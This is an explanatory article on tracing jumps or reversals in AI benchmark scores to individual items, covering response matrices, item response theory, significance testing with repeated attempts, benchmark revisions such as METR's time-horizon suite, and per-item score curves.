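# Tracing a jump or reversal in an AI benchmark score to the items behind it

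## What an aggregate score hides when its trend breaks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. The result is usually a single percentage, which people track across model releases to measure progress. Sometimes the score jumps, levels off or falls in a way that people wouldn't have predicted from earlier scores. For instance, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, according to work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou cited in Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* (2026). Nobody can tell from the two percentages alone which questions account for the drop or what caused it.

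The evidence is in the records of individual questions, if anyone kept them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, argues that only such records can separate genuine gains from artifacts, which are score changes caused by the test, its scoring, its administration or exposure to its questions rather than by the capability under test. Its example is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam designed to be harder than its predecessor, MMLU, and covering a range of academic subjects. Yet models released after June 2024 score markedly higher on MMLU-Pro than models from before November 2023 scored on MMLU. Possible explanations are better models, a test that has become too easy to tell models apart, and test questions in the training data.

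### From items to one percentage

An item is one separately scored task, such as a single exam question or a whole programming assignment. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get an item right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Careful evaluators therefore repeat each item and record its pass rate, the share of attempts the model gets right. A model that solves a problem in 35 of 50 attempts has a pass rate of 0.70 on it. With one attempt, the pass rate can only be 0 or 1. The aggregate score is the average of the item scores, usually written as a percentage.

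Item-level results fit into a response matrix, a table with one row per model, one column per item and a score in each cell. School testing uses the same table with students as the rows (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026, *A Measurement Science Roadmap*). The average across a row is that model's aggregate score, and the average down a column is a rough measure of how easy that item is for the models in the table.

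Two models can have nearly the same average score and still differ a good deal in which questions they answer correctly. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe two models whose totals on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of mostly reasoning tasks, differ by seven correct answers out of 5,761. One is better at questions about adjective order, the other at logical deduction.

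A trend break is a jump, stall or reversal in the aggregate score that the earlier trend did not predict. Xu and Wu recorded a small one in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026). They ran three successive OpenAI models 50 times on each of 100 olympiad mathematics problems from Omni-MATH hard. GPT-5.4 averaged 45.7%, GPT-5.5 averaged 53.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 48.9%. The score rose 7.3 percentage points and then fell 4.1, which looks like a reversal, although two steps make a very short trend.

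Plain arithmetic connects such a change to the items. For a benchmark of N items, with an old and a new pass rate p on each item i:

aggregate change = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ,new − pᵢ,old)

Both aggregate scores are averages over the same N items, so the difference between them is the average of the item-by-item changes. Each item contributes its own change divided by N, and these contributions add up exactly to the aggregate change. This requires no theory of ability, but both runs must use the same items. Some benchmarks average within each subject first and then across subjects. An item from a small subject then counts for more, and its change should be multiplied by its actual weight instead of 1/N.

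*AI is ready, but are the students* (2026) compares GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the TUG-K, a 26-item physics test about graphs of motion. The average score rose from 43% to 84%. On item 24, the pass rate rose from 1.6% to 100%, which contributed 98.4/26, or about 3.8 points, to the 41-point gain. On item 14, it fell from 81.6% to 40%, which reduced the overall gain by 1.6 points, from nearly 43 to 41.

The size of a break differs from the size of the change in score. If the Omni-MATH score had kept rising at its earlier rate, GPT-5.6 Sol would have reached 60.3%, so it fell 11.4 points short of the trend even though the score dropped by only 4.1 points. Dividing the shortfall among the items would require extending each item's own trend, which soon gives impossible values: an item whose pass rate went from 0.2 to 0.9 would have an expected pass rate of 1.6. It is safer to take the observed change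 between neighbouring models, divide it among the items, and compare the result with the same division for an earlier step that looked ordinary.

### Three ways to gain ten points

The same change in an aggregate score can come from very different changes on individual items. Cacioli distinguishes three patterns that would each produce a two-point gain: a small improvement on every item, a large improvement on a minority of items with no change on the others, and a mix of improvements and declines in which the improvements are slightly larger in total.

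The score on a 100-item benchmark can rise from 40 to 50 in several ways. In a uniform gain, the pass rate on every item rises from 0.40 to 0.50, so each item contributes a tenth of a point. In a few-item jump, the old model always solves 40 items and never solves the other 60. The new model solves 10 of those 60 every time and nothing else changes, so each of the 10 contributes a full point. In an offsetting change, the old model has the same results, but the new one solves 30 of the items the old model failed and fails 20 of the items it solved.

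| Pattern | Items up | Items down | Items unchanged | Sum of gains | Sum of losses | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform gain | 100 | 0 | 0 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Few-item jump | 10 | 0 | 90 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Offsetting change | 30 | 20 | 50 | +30 | −20 | +10 |

The uniform gain and the few-item jump do no harm to someone whose software depends on the model, but under the offsetting change half of what used to work has stopped working. If the ten items that rose most are removed, the few-item jump disappears, while the uniform gain is still ten points on the remaining 90 items. The net gain from the offsetting change also disappears, because twenty gains and twenty losses remain, although that change involves five times as many items as the few-item jump. Checking only whether the gain remains after its best items are removed would therefore not distinguish the offsetting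 change from the few-item jump.

With only one attempt per item, the uniform gain produces records that look exactly like the offsetting change, even though no item's pass rate has fallen. When each item's pass rate rises from 0.4 to 0.5, about 30 of the 100 items (0.6 × 0.5 × 100) will turn from wrong to right, and about 20 (0.4 × 0.5 × 100) will turn from right to wrong.

Running each item several times removes much of this ambiguity, and studies that did so found that some items improved while others got worse. Cacioli ran pairs of small open models ten times on each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro items and counted a change as reliable only if it was large relative to the estimated measurement error. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the score rose by 1.6 points, with 11.0% of items reliably better, 10.3% reliably worse and the rest showing no reliable change. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, it rose by 2.8 points,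 with 15.3% reliably better and 12.7% reliably worse. The evidence for the Qwen losses is weaker, because shuffling the version labels could produce as many.

Xu and Wu used 50 attempts per item and a stricter test, and found both reliable gains and reliable losses in all nine comparisons across three benchmarks and three pairs of models. The 7.3-point rise on Omni-MATH hard included 17 problems that improved and 6 that got worse. The 4.1-point fall included 15 that got worse and 9 that improved. They chose benchmarks on which the models passed many items only some of the time, so the shares of items that changed are probably higher than they would be on a test the models had nearly mastered.

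A score that stays the same can hide as many changes in individual items as one that moves. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines 1,707 comparisons between a model and a compressed version of it that takes up less memory. The two accuracies were exactly equal in 145 comparisons, but some items had changed in 128 of those. In the most extreme case, a 198-item subject of MMLU, 34 items (17.17%) went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right. Exact ties are more likely on a short test, and this case comes from the noisier part of the data.

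### The working rule

As a rule of thumb, a break in the trend suggests an artifact if it is concentrated in a few odd items, and a real change in the model if it is spread across the items.

An error in the answer key affects only the mis-keyed items, and a scoring program that stops accepting fractions affects only the items whose answers are fractions. On this view, test questions that leak into the training data raise scores on those questions and little else. A model that has become better at mathematics ought to do better on mathematics problems generally, including those that nobody could have leaked or mis-keyed. Someone reasoning this way would suspect a jump that came from a few items and accept a uniform gain as progress.

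The claim that a broad change reflects ability and a narrow one reflects an artifact still needs testing. A new time limit could affect every item without any change in ability, and a real skill could matter for only ten items. The rule also does not cover gains and losses that offset each other. A change in fifty items out of a hundred is broad, but a general improvement in mathematics does not explain why the model now fails twenty problems that it used to solve.

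### What a rise in ability does to each item

To apply the rule at all, an analyst needs to know what a general improvement would look like item by item. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, gives a prediction. Its two-parameter version, which *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026) and other recent work apply to language models, puts the probability P that a model gets an item right at

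P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, a single number for each model. Each item has a difficulty b on the same scale, and a model whose ability equals b has an even chance of success. Each item also has a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When a is large, models slightly below the item's difficulty nearly always fail and models slightly above it nearly always succeed. With a small a, the chance of success climbs slowly over a wide range of ability. In a simpler version, the Rasch model, every item has the same a. Researchers estimate all these numbers together from the response matrix.

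Luo and colleagues note that as long as the discrimination parameter a is positive, a model with higher ability θ has a higher predicted chance of success on every item. This is the best argument for the working rule, because it makes a gain on ten items with none on the other ninety look wrong.

But the formula predicts different gains for different items. The slope of the curve is a × P × (1 − P), which is greatest where P is one half and near zero where P is close to 0 or 1. If ability rises from 0 to 1 and a = 1, the pass rate on an item of difficulty 0 goes from 0.50 to 0.73. On an item of difficulty 4 it goes from 0.02 to 0.05, and on an item of difficulty −4 from 0.98 to 0.99, changes that few evaluations could detect. Discrimination, a, matters just as much. For an item of difficulty 0.5, the same rise in ability moves the pass rate from 0.43 to 0.57 if a is 0.6, and from 0.05 to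 0.95 if a is 6. That tenfold spread is realistic, since *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) finds that discriminations vary by about that much within each of the eight benchmarks it examines. If a benchmark had ten high-discrimination items of the right difficulty and ninety items that were far too easy or far too hard, an ordinary rise in ability would produce something close to the few-item jump.

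*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder form of this in data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Recent gains appeared to have shifted towards harder tasks, but a Rasch model in which a single ability rose and nothing else changed largely reproduced that pattern.

The useful comparison is therefore between each item's actual change and the change the formula predicts. A common shift is a change in ability that moves every item by the predicted amount. Item drift is a change on one item beyond that amount. The offsetting change must involve item drift, because a single change in θ cannot raise scores on some items and lower them on others. A related concept in testing is differential item functioning, which Truong and colleagues define as a difference between groups in the chance of success on an item when underlying ability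 is the same. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies this concept to translated benchmarks to find out whether a translation makes the whole test harder or only particular items.

The predictions depend on how accurate the estimates of a, b and θ are. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations across 18,000 conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* and found that the methods able to handle large benchmarks can give unreliable results about items when there are few models or their abilities are close together. The averaging identity doesn't use these estimates, so it makes sense to compute the contributions first and apply the formula afterwards.

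### The order of the work

An investigator first collects both models' scores on the same items, under the same harness (the software, prompts, tools and limits used to run a model). Many items will appear to have changed only because a second attempt came out differently from the first, so the next step is to filter out this noise. For each remaining item, plotting its scores across successive models shows whether it jumped at the break or had been climbing for several releases.

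The analyst then splits the items by difficulty, topic, correct answer and scoring rule to see whether the changed ones have something in common, and measures how concentrated the change is. Once these steps have shortened the list, the analyst inspects the remaining items by reading the questions, the answer keys and the models' responses, which is slow. Finally, the analyst judges the cause, using the working rule as one piece of evidence alongside the findings from the inspection.

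## Collecting comparable records and separating changed items from noise

Subtracting one model's item scores from another's makes sense only if both models took the same test. The item wording, answer key, prompts, harness and scoring rules must all match, as must the settings that control how long a model may reason and which tools it may call. An investigator who works from other people's records should check all of this before calculating anything.

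### What a usable record contains

OpenEval, the archive that accompanies *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, is a good example of how to keep such records. It holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each entry lists an item's identifier, benchmark name and version, original text and reference answers, followed by the responses to that item. Each response comes with the input the model received, the model's configuration and one or more scores. Because the original text and the input are stored separately, an analyst can see when two evaluators gave their models the same question with different instructions.

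The archive has about 67 responses per item, and between 11 and 252 models answered the items in each dataset, so it probably has few repeated attempts by the same model. This limits its use for studying a single item.

Some mismatches are easy to fix. If the scoring rules changed and the evaluators kept the full responses, an analyst can rescore the old ones under the new rules. Xu and Wu found that a 3.9-point fall on IFBench, a test of instruction following, almost disappeared when they rescored the same responses with more tolerance for formatting. A changed prompt or harness is harder to fix, because someone has to run the old model again and its developer may have withdrawn it. Partly for this reason, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a new set of tasks and a new harness, has new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models METR had measured before.

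Models run at the same setting can use different amounts of computation. Xu and Wu set the reasoning effort to "medium" for all three GPT models, but on Omni-MATH hard, GPT-5.4 used an average of 8,098 tokens (word fragments) per attempt, counting both the problem and the response, while GPT-5.5 used 4,150. Someone choosing between the two products would treat this as part of the difference between the models, but someone asking which is better at mathematics might want to give both the same amount of computation.

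METR tested the effect of the harness alone when it moved from Vivaria, which it had built, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the same older tasks in both. Two models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in Vivaria. Only three tasks differed significantly on their own, but 51 had a higher average score in Vivaria and 31 in Inspect. METR looked at the outlying tasks and found nothing systematic. This is a problem for the working rule, because changing the harness without changing the models seems to have produced a small difference spread over many items.

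### When the item set changes

Benchmark maintainers add items, drop faulty ones and rewrite others. A comparison across such a revision mixes changes in the model with changes in the test, but an analyst can separate them exactly if the score is a plain average. Let C be the items common to both versions, A the *a* items that the maintainers added and D the *d* items they dropped. Write new(C) for the new model's average score on the common items, old(D) for the old model's average on the dropped ones, and so on. Then

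aggregate change = [new(C) − old(C)] + (a/N_new) × [new(A) − new(C)] − (d/N_old) × [old(D) − old(C)]

where N_old and N_new are the numbers of items in the two versions. The first bracket is the change on common items. The other two terms are the effects of adding and dropping items, and they are zero if the added and dropped items are exactly as hard as the common ones for the model concerned.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, and its maintainers drop 10 and add 30. The old model scored 50% on the 90 common items and 20% on the dropped ones, so its published score was 47%. The new model scores 52% on the common items and 80% on the added ones, so its published score is 59%. Of the 12-point rise, only the 2 points from the common items are evidence of improvement. Another 7 points come from the added items, and 3 come from dropping items on which the old model scored low.

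An item with new wording or a new answer key should count as one dropped item and one added item, even if it keeps its old name. This can shrink the common set considerably. METR's revision took its suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15, so 155 tasks appear in both versions. But METR also updated 53 of those, changing the definition of 27, the estimate of how long a human would need for 13, and both for another 13. That left 102 tasks unchanged.

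METR's headline measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model should succeed half the time. It comes from a fitted curve:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This resembles the item response formula with human time in place of estimated difficulty, except that the slope is a parameter of the model instead of the item. The formula for splitting a score doesn't apply to the horizon because the horizon is not an average of item scores. An analyst has to refit the curve for each combination of tasks and harness and compare the results.

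METR first published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) for Claude Opus 4.5. It warned in its announcement, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, that the suite had too few long tasks to put a confident upper limit on the figure. The horizon was 270 minutes with the same tasks in the new harness, and 320 minutes with the new tasks as well. The new harness therefore lowered the horizon by 19 minutes and the new tasks raised it by 50, for a net rise of 31 minutes for the same model.

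Even this split depends on which change comes first. METR ran o3 under all four combinations:

| o3's time horizon | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria (old harness) | 94 min | 116 min |
| Inspect (new harness) | 78 min | 119 min |

If the harness changes first, it lowers o3's estimate by 16 minutes and the new tasks then add 41. If the tasks change first, they add 22 minutes and the harness adds 3. Some of the difference between the two orders is probably chance variation between runs. The confidence intervals are much wider than any of these differences (170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the new suite), but they overstate the uncertainty of a comparison in which most of the tasks are the same, because they include variation from drawing new tasks as well as from making new attempts.

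The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% but raised GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. As a result, the estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The rise from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 is 109% on the old suite and 50% on the new one. Comparing GPT-5's old estimate with Opus 4.5's new one would wrongly give a rise of 132%.

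Comparable records also have to use the same curve-fitting method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the fitting, and correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The figure of 320 minutes predates that correction, so it doesn't belong on the same chart as later figures.

In the same work, leaving out the 34 publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research problems. Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5 on four of them, including one on which the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. A model might have trained on public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that Opus 4.6 had not, and simple checks found no evidence of memorisation. METR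 considers the scores legitimate and the drop an example of how much a few tasks can change the result.

### How much an unchanged item moves

Once the records match, chance is the next problem. If a model has a true pass rate p on an item and makes K independent attempts, the measured pass rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/K). The standard error is the typical distance between a measurement and the true value. For the difference between two models with K attempts each, it is

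SE = √(p_old(1 − p_old)/K + p_new(1 − p_new)/K)

The noise is greatest at a pass rate of 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 and 1:

| Attempts per model | SE of the difference at p = 0.5 | SE of the difference at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

METR typically makes eight attempts per task. With ten attempts, an item's pass rate of 0.5 would have to change by about 0.44 (1.96 standard errors) to be significant at the usual 5% level. With fifty, a change of about 0.20 is enough, since quadrupling the number of attempts halves the noise.

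The aggregate score is much less noisy than the scores on individual items. On a 100-item benchmark with ten attempts per item, the sampling error of the aggregate change is at most about 2.2 points, because the errors on different items largely cancel. A team can therefore have solid evidence that a score rose by ten points without being able to identify the items responsible.

An evaluator needs about 20 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in one item's success rate from 0.3 to 0.7 at the 5% significance level. Detecting a change from 0.4 to 0.6 takes nearly 100 attempts per model. Testing many items at once raises both numbers.

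### Four safeguards against false alarms

Fisher's exact test measures how surprising a difference would be if the two models were equally good at an item. Suppose the old model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and the new one in 8 of 10. If the models were equally good, every way of distributing the 11 successes over the 20 attempts would be equally likely. The p-value is the share of these arrangements that produce a split between the models no more likely than the observed one, whichever model it favours. Here it is about 7%, so even a rise from 30% to 80% is not significant at the usual 5% level. With 50 attempts per model, the same rise, from 15 successes to 40, has a p-value well below 0.01%.

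Testing hundreds of items creates a second source of error. If none of 500 items had changed, a 5% test could still flag up to 25 of them on average. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. It sorts the p-values of all m items from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no larger than 0.05 × k/m, and flags every item up to that rank. On a 100-item benchmark, flagging ten items requires the tenth-smallest p-value to be 0.005 or less.

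A statistically significant change can still be too small to matter, particularly near pass rates of 0 and 1, where there is little noise. An analyst can also require a minimum effect size, such as a change in pass rate of at least 0.2.

The last safeguard is a permutation null, which runs the whole procedure on data with any real difference between the models removed. For each item, the analyst pools both models' attempts and randomly splits them into two groups of K. Both groups now come from the same mixture, so any item the procedure flags is a false alarm. Repeating this many times shows how many false alarms to expect.

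### Fifty attempts on 900 items

Xu and Wu used all four safeguards. They compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 500 items from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, 100 from Omni-MATH hard and all 300 from IFBench. Between 30 July and 13 August 2026, they collected 50 responses per item from each model, 135,000 in total, changing only the model's name between runs. They counted an item as reliably changed if the change in its pass rate was at least 0.2 and was significant under Fisher's test, with the false discovery rate held at 5%. They counted an item as practically equivalent if the 95% confidence interval for the change lay entirely between −0.2 and 0.2, and as inconclusive if it met neither criterion.

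| Upgrade | Benchmark | Score change (points) | Reliably better (%) | Reliably worse (%) | Practically equivalent (%) | Inconclusive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2 | 5.0 | 77.0 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0 | 6.0 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 55.7 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 80.4 | 7.6 |
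| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 57.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8 | 4.8 | 76.8 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7 | 13.3 | 54.3 | 21.7 |

Every row has both gains and losses. The last three rows reuse the responses behind the first six, so the nine comparisons are not all independent. They also show that some changes did not last. On Omni-MATH hard, 23 problems changed reliably at the first upgrade and 24 at the second, but only 15 differ reliably between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

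The results don't depend much on the minimum effect size. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds at most two percentage points to the share of changed items, because with 50 attempts, a change smaller than 0.2 rarely passes the significance test. Raising it to 0.25 lowers the share by more, up to six points on Omni-MATH hard, but every row still has both gains and losses.

Xu and Wu also ran 1,000 shuffles for each comparison, and the 95th percentile of the share of flagged items was zero every time. This was almost inevitable, because when no item has changed, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags anything at all in at most about 5% of cases. They conclude from the zeros that all the changes they found lie above the noise. The shuffles are a useful check that the procedure works as designed, but they don't prove that each flagged change is real. The table contains 457 flagged changes, and a false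 discovery rate of 5% allows about 23 of them to be false.

The expected number of false alarms is too small to account for the losses. The row with the fewest losses, Omni-MATH hard from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, has five among its 15 changes, and the expected number of false alarms among those 15 is below one.

The percentages depend on the benchmarks chosen. Xu and Wu tried 30 items from each of eleven candidate benchmarks and looked for items with pass rates between 0.1 and 0.9 in at least one model. On Omni-MATH hard, 21 of the 30 items qualified, but only two did on MMLU-Pro.

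### Testing the reliable change index

For the Llama and Qwen comparisons, Cacioli relied on the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. To estimate a model's reliability r, Cacioli repeatedly split each item's ten attempts into two random halves and correlated the two sets of pass rates across items, with a correction for the halved number of attempts. The measurement error is then

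SEM = SD(p) × √(1 − r)

where SD(p) is the spread of pass rates across items. The two models' errors combine into S_diff = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²), and an item counts as reliably changed if its pass rate moves by more than 1.96 × S_diff. For Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the reliabilities were 0.973 and 0.966, which gave an S_diff of 0.085 and a cutoff of 0.167. The cutoff for the Qwen pair was 0.107. Pass rates from ten attempts move in steps of 0.1, so under either cutoff two extra correct answers in ten should be enough.

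This cutoff is too low for items with noisy results. The index applies the same average error to every item, and items with no variation pull that average down. Llama 3 got 906 of the 2,000 items wrong every time and 524 right every time. At a pass rate of 0.5, the binomial standard error of the difference is 0.22, so a cutoff of 0.167 is about three-quarters of a standard error. An unchanged item at that pass rate will still differ by two or more answers in ten, and so exceed the cutoff, about half the time.

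Cacioli acknowledges that noise varies between items, and reports that calculating the error separately for each level of difficulty classed even more changes as reliable. This suggests that the single cutoff is cautious, but the binomial formula suggests that it is not cautious for items of middling difficulty. Grouping items by pass rate also narrows the spread SD(p) within each group, which would artificially shrink the estimated error unless the reliability was estimated again for each group. Cacioli suggests that a beta-binomial model, which lets success rates vary more than a plain binomial allows, would fit such data better. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, found that such a model fitted agents' results on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, better than a plain binomial.

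Cacioli also concluded from the high reliabilities that three attempts per item are sufficient. They may be sufficient for ranking items from easy to hard, because items differ so much in difficulty that even a crude measurement puts them in roughly the right order. Detecting a change on one item is much harder, because with three attempts per model, the standard error of the difference between two models' pass rates is 0.41 when both rates are 0.5.

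The published counts for Llama are also inconsistent. On the full benchmark, 11.0% of items got better and 10.3% got worse, which is 220 and 206 items, or 426 in total. But among the 952 items left after excluding those that both models always got right or always got wrong, the shares are 33.7% and 28.4%, which is 321 and 270 items, or 591 in total. The excluded items did not change, so the two totals should be equal, as they are for Qwen. The larger count probably includes items that changed by two answers in ten, while the smaller count includes only those that changed by at least three. This would also fit the average changes that Cacioli reports. Even with a threshold of three in ten, about a quarter of unchanged items with a pass rate of 0.5 would count as reliably changed.

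The permutation null has a different problem. Cacioli shuffles blocks, and the results suggest that each block was a whole item, so all ten of one model's attempts were swapped with all ten of the other's. Such a swap turns a gain of 0.5 into a loss of 0.5 but never shrinks the change. The number of "gains" after shuffling is then the number of heads when a coin is flipped once for each flagged item. The 95th percentile is about 230 heads for 426 flips and about 299 for 560 flips (the number of flagged Qwen items), close to the 229 and 299 that Cacioli reports.

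If so, this null tests whether gains outnumber losses, not whether the changes are noise. For Llama, the study also compares the larger counts of 321 and 270 with a threshold of 229, which fits the smaller total. The counts from that smaller total, 220 and 206, are both below the threshold, so Llama's gains do not outnumber its losses by more than coin flips could explain. The 254 Qwen losses fell below their threshold of 299, but under this kind of shuffle that means only that losses were not in the majority.

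A rough calculation from the published averages gives better evidence that some items got worse. The 952 Llama items moved up or down by an average of 0.31, for a total of about 295 items' worth of pass rate. The net gain of 1.6 points on 2,000 items equals 32, so gains must total about 163 and losses about 131. With ten attempts per model, an unchanged item at a pass rate of 0.5, where noise is greatest, moves by 0.18 on average, half the time downwards. Noise alone would therefore account for losses of about 84 at most. For Qwen, the same calculation gives losses of about 190, of which noise could explain 57. Both updates therefore did make some items worse, as Cacioli concluded, but the index doesn't reliably show which ones.

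### What a single attempt misses

Most published results use one attempt per item, and Cacioli estimates that such data miss 42% of real changes. The study compared the index with greedy runs of the two Llama models, in which a model always picks its most probable next word and gives a single answer. Of the 425 items that the index classed as changed, 179 had the same result in both greedy runs.

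The 42% figure is accurate only if the index is always right. Some of the 425 items probably had not changed, and the greedy runs were right to show no difference on those. The greedy answers were also generated differently from the ten random attempts, so part of the disagreement may be unrelated to sample size. The 42% therefore estimates how often two imperfect methods disagree. Cacioli also writes that single runs falsely flag 25% of unchanged items, but that figure is 83 of the 329 items that the greedy runs flagged. Those 83 items are about 5% of the items the index classed as unchanged.

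Xu and Wu provide a better reference for this comparison because they drew one attempt at random from the same 50 they used to classify each item. Of their 457 reliable changes, 232 (51%) showed no difference between the single attempts, 207 showed a change in the right direction and 18 showed one in the wrong direction. Single attempts also produced 171 apparent changes on items that were practically equivalent or inconclusive, so only about half of the 396 apparent changes matched a reliable change.

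A miss rate of this size is to be expected. If an item's pass rate rises from 0.3 to 0.8, a single attempt by each model shows the improvement 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8), no difference 38% of the time and a decline 6% of the time. The miss rate depends on how large the changes are, so an analyst cannot assume that 42% or 51% will hold on another benchmark. Xu and Wu add that their full procedure finds none of the 457 changes from single attempts, but this would happen with any data, because the p-value in Fisher's test is always 1 when each model has only one attempt per item.

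### What the filter leaves out

Filtering items individually can mislead an analyst about how many items a break affects. In the uniform gain from 0.40 to 0.50 on 100 items, the change on each item is only about one standard error even with 50 attempts per model, so Xu and Wu's criteria would flag few items or none. But the aggregate rise of ten points is about ten times its standard error. An analyst who looked only at the flagged items would miss a real improvement across the entire benchmark.

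The filter easily flags large changes on a few items but can miss small changes on many, so a list of flagged items tends to make a break look more concentrated than it was. The flagged changes are also somewhat exaggerated on average, because an item is more likely to be flagged if chance pushed its measured change away from zero. It is better to calculate the aggregate change from all items and use the filter only to choose which ones to examine individually.

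Groups of items are also useful when repeated attempts are too expensive or the old model is no longer available. With one attempt per model, the standard error of the change on a single item can be as high as 0.71, but for the average change over 40 such items it is about 0.11, roughly what 50 attempts give on one item. The analyst has to choose the groups, for example by topic, before looking at which items changed, because a group of the items that changed most will show a large change even if every change is due to chance.

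## Drawing a score curve for each item

An analyst plots an item's pass rate across a series of models to see whether it changed suddenly, because comparing only two models can show that it changed but not how abruptly.

### Choosing the horizontal axis

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, works best as the horizontal axis for a family of models that one developer trained by the same recipe at different sizes. It usually goes on a logarithmic scale, because compute tends to multiply from one model size to the next. Developers of commercial models rarely publish the figure, so the release date is often the only choice for them. A jump between two release dates is harder to interpret, since successive releases can differ in training data and methods as well as size.

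A third option for the horizontal axis is the number of attempts by a single model. The vertical axis then shows pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which never falls as k grows. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar axis, the number of tokens a model has consumed. Each run's curve stays at zero until the run first reaches its score, then stays at that score, forming a step. In that paper, gains between model generations came mainly from completing more tasks and completing them more reliably, and less from using fewer tokens.

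A heat map fits hundreds of item curves on one page, which is easier to read than a separate chart for each. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) colours each cell of the response matrix by the probability of a correct response. If the analyst sorts the models by compute or date, and the items by the first model that passes them, items that changed at the same model form a block with a straight edge.

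### Five common shapes

The invented figures below show pass rates for six successive models, with 50 attempts per item. The aggregate score jumps between the fourth and fifth models.

| Shape | Pass rates of the six models | Change at the break |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.02, 0.00, 0.02, 0.00, 0.02, 0.02 | +0.02 |
| Gradual | 0.10, 0.24, 0.38, 0.54, 0.70, 0.82 | +0.16 |
| Step | 0.02, 0.04, 0.02, 0.06, 0.94, 0.96 | +0.88 |
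| U-shaped | 0.50, 0.30, 0.16, 0.20, 0.48, 0.76 | +0.28 |
| Falling | 0.92, 0.90, 0.84, 0.70, 0.52, 0.40 | −0.18 |

A flat curve can lie at 0, at 1 or at the level of guessing, which is 0.25 on a question with four options. Flat items contribute almost nothing to the break, though a flat line at 0 can hide slow progress, because a model with a true pass rate of 0.01 will fail all 50 attempts about 60% of the time. The item with the sudden step can explain why the trend broke. The gradual item also contributes to the break but can't explain it, because it rose by about as much in each of the two previous releases. The U-shaped curve, a pattern that some hard questions show, had already turned upwards before the break, and the falling curve had been declining for several releases. Small wiggles in these curves may be sampling noise.

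A steep but smooth curve can look like a step if the models tested are too far apart in ability. Under the two-parameter item response formula, an item's pass rate rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over about 4.4/a units of ability, where a is the item's discrimination. If two neighbouring models differ by more than that, one can fall near the bottom of the curve and the next near the top. For example, results from only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on item 24 of the TUG-K physics test cannot show whether the pass rate jumped or rose gradually. An analyst would have to test models released in between or, if the developer has published them, checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

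### How the curves add up

Suppose each of 100 items goes from never solved to always solved at some level of compute, and an evaluator tests eleven models, each trained with twice the compute of the one before. If ten items become solvable between each model and the next, the aggregate score rises in a straight line from 0 to 100, even though no item improved gradually. If 40 items become solvable between the fifth and sixth models and the other 60 are spread evenly across all ten steps, the score rises by 46 points between those two models and by 6 points at every other step.

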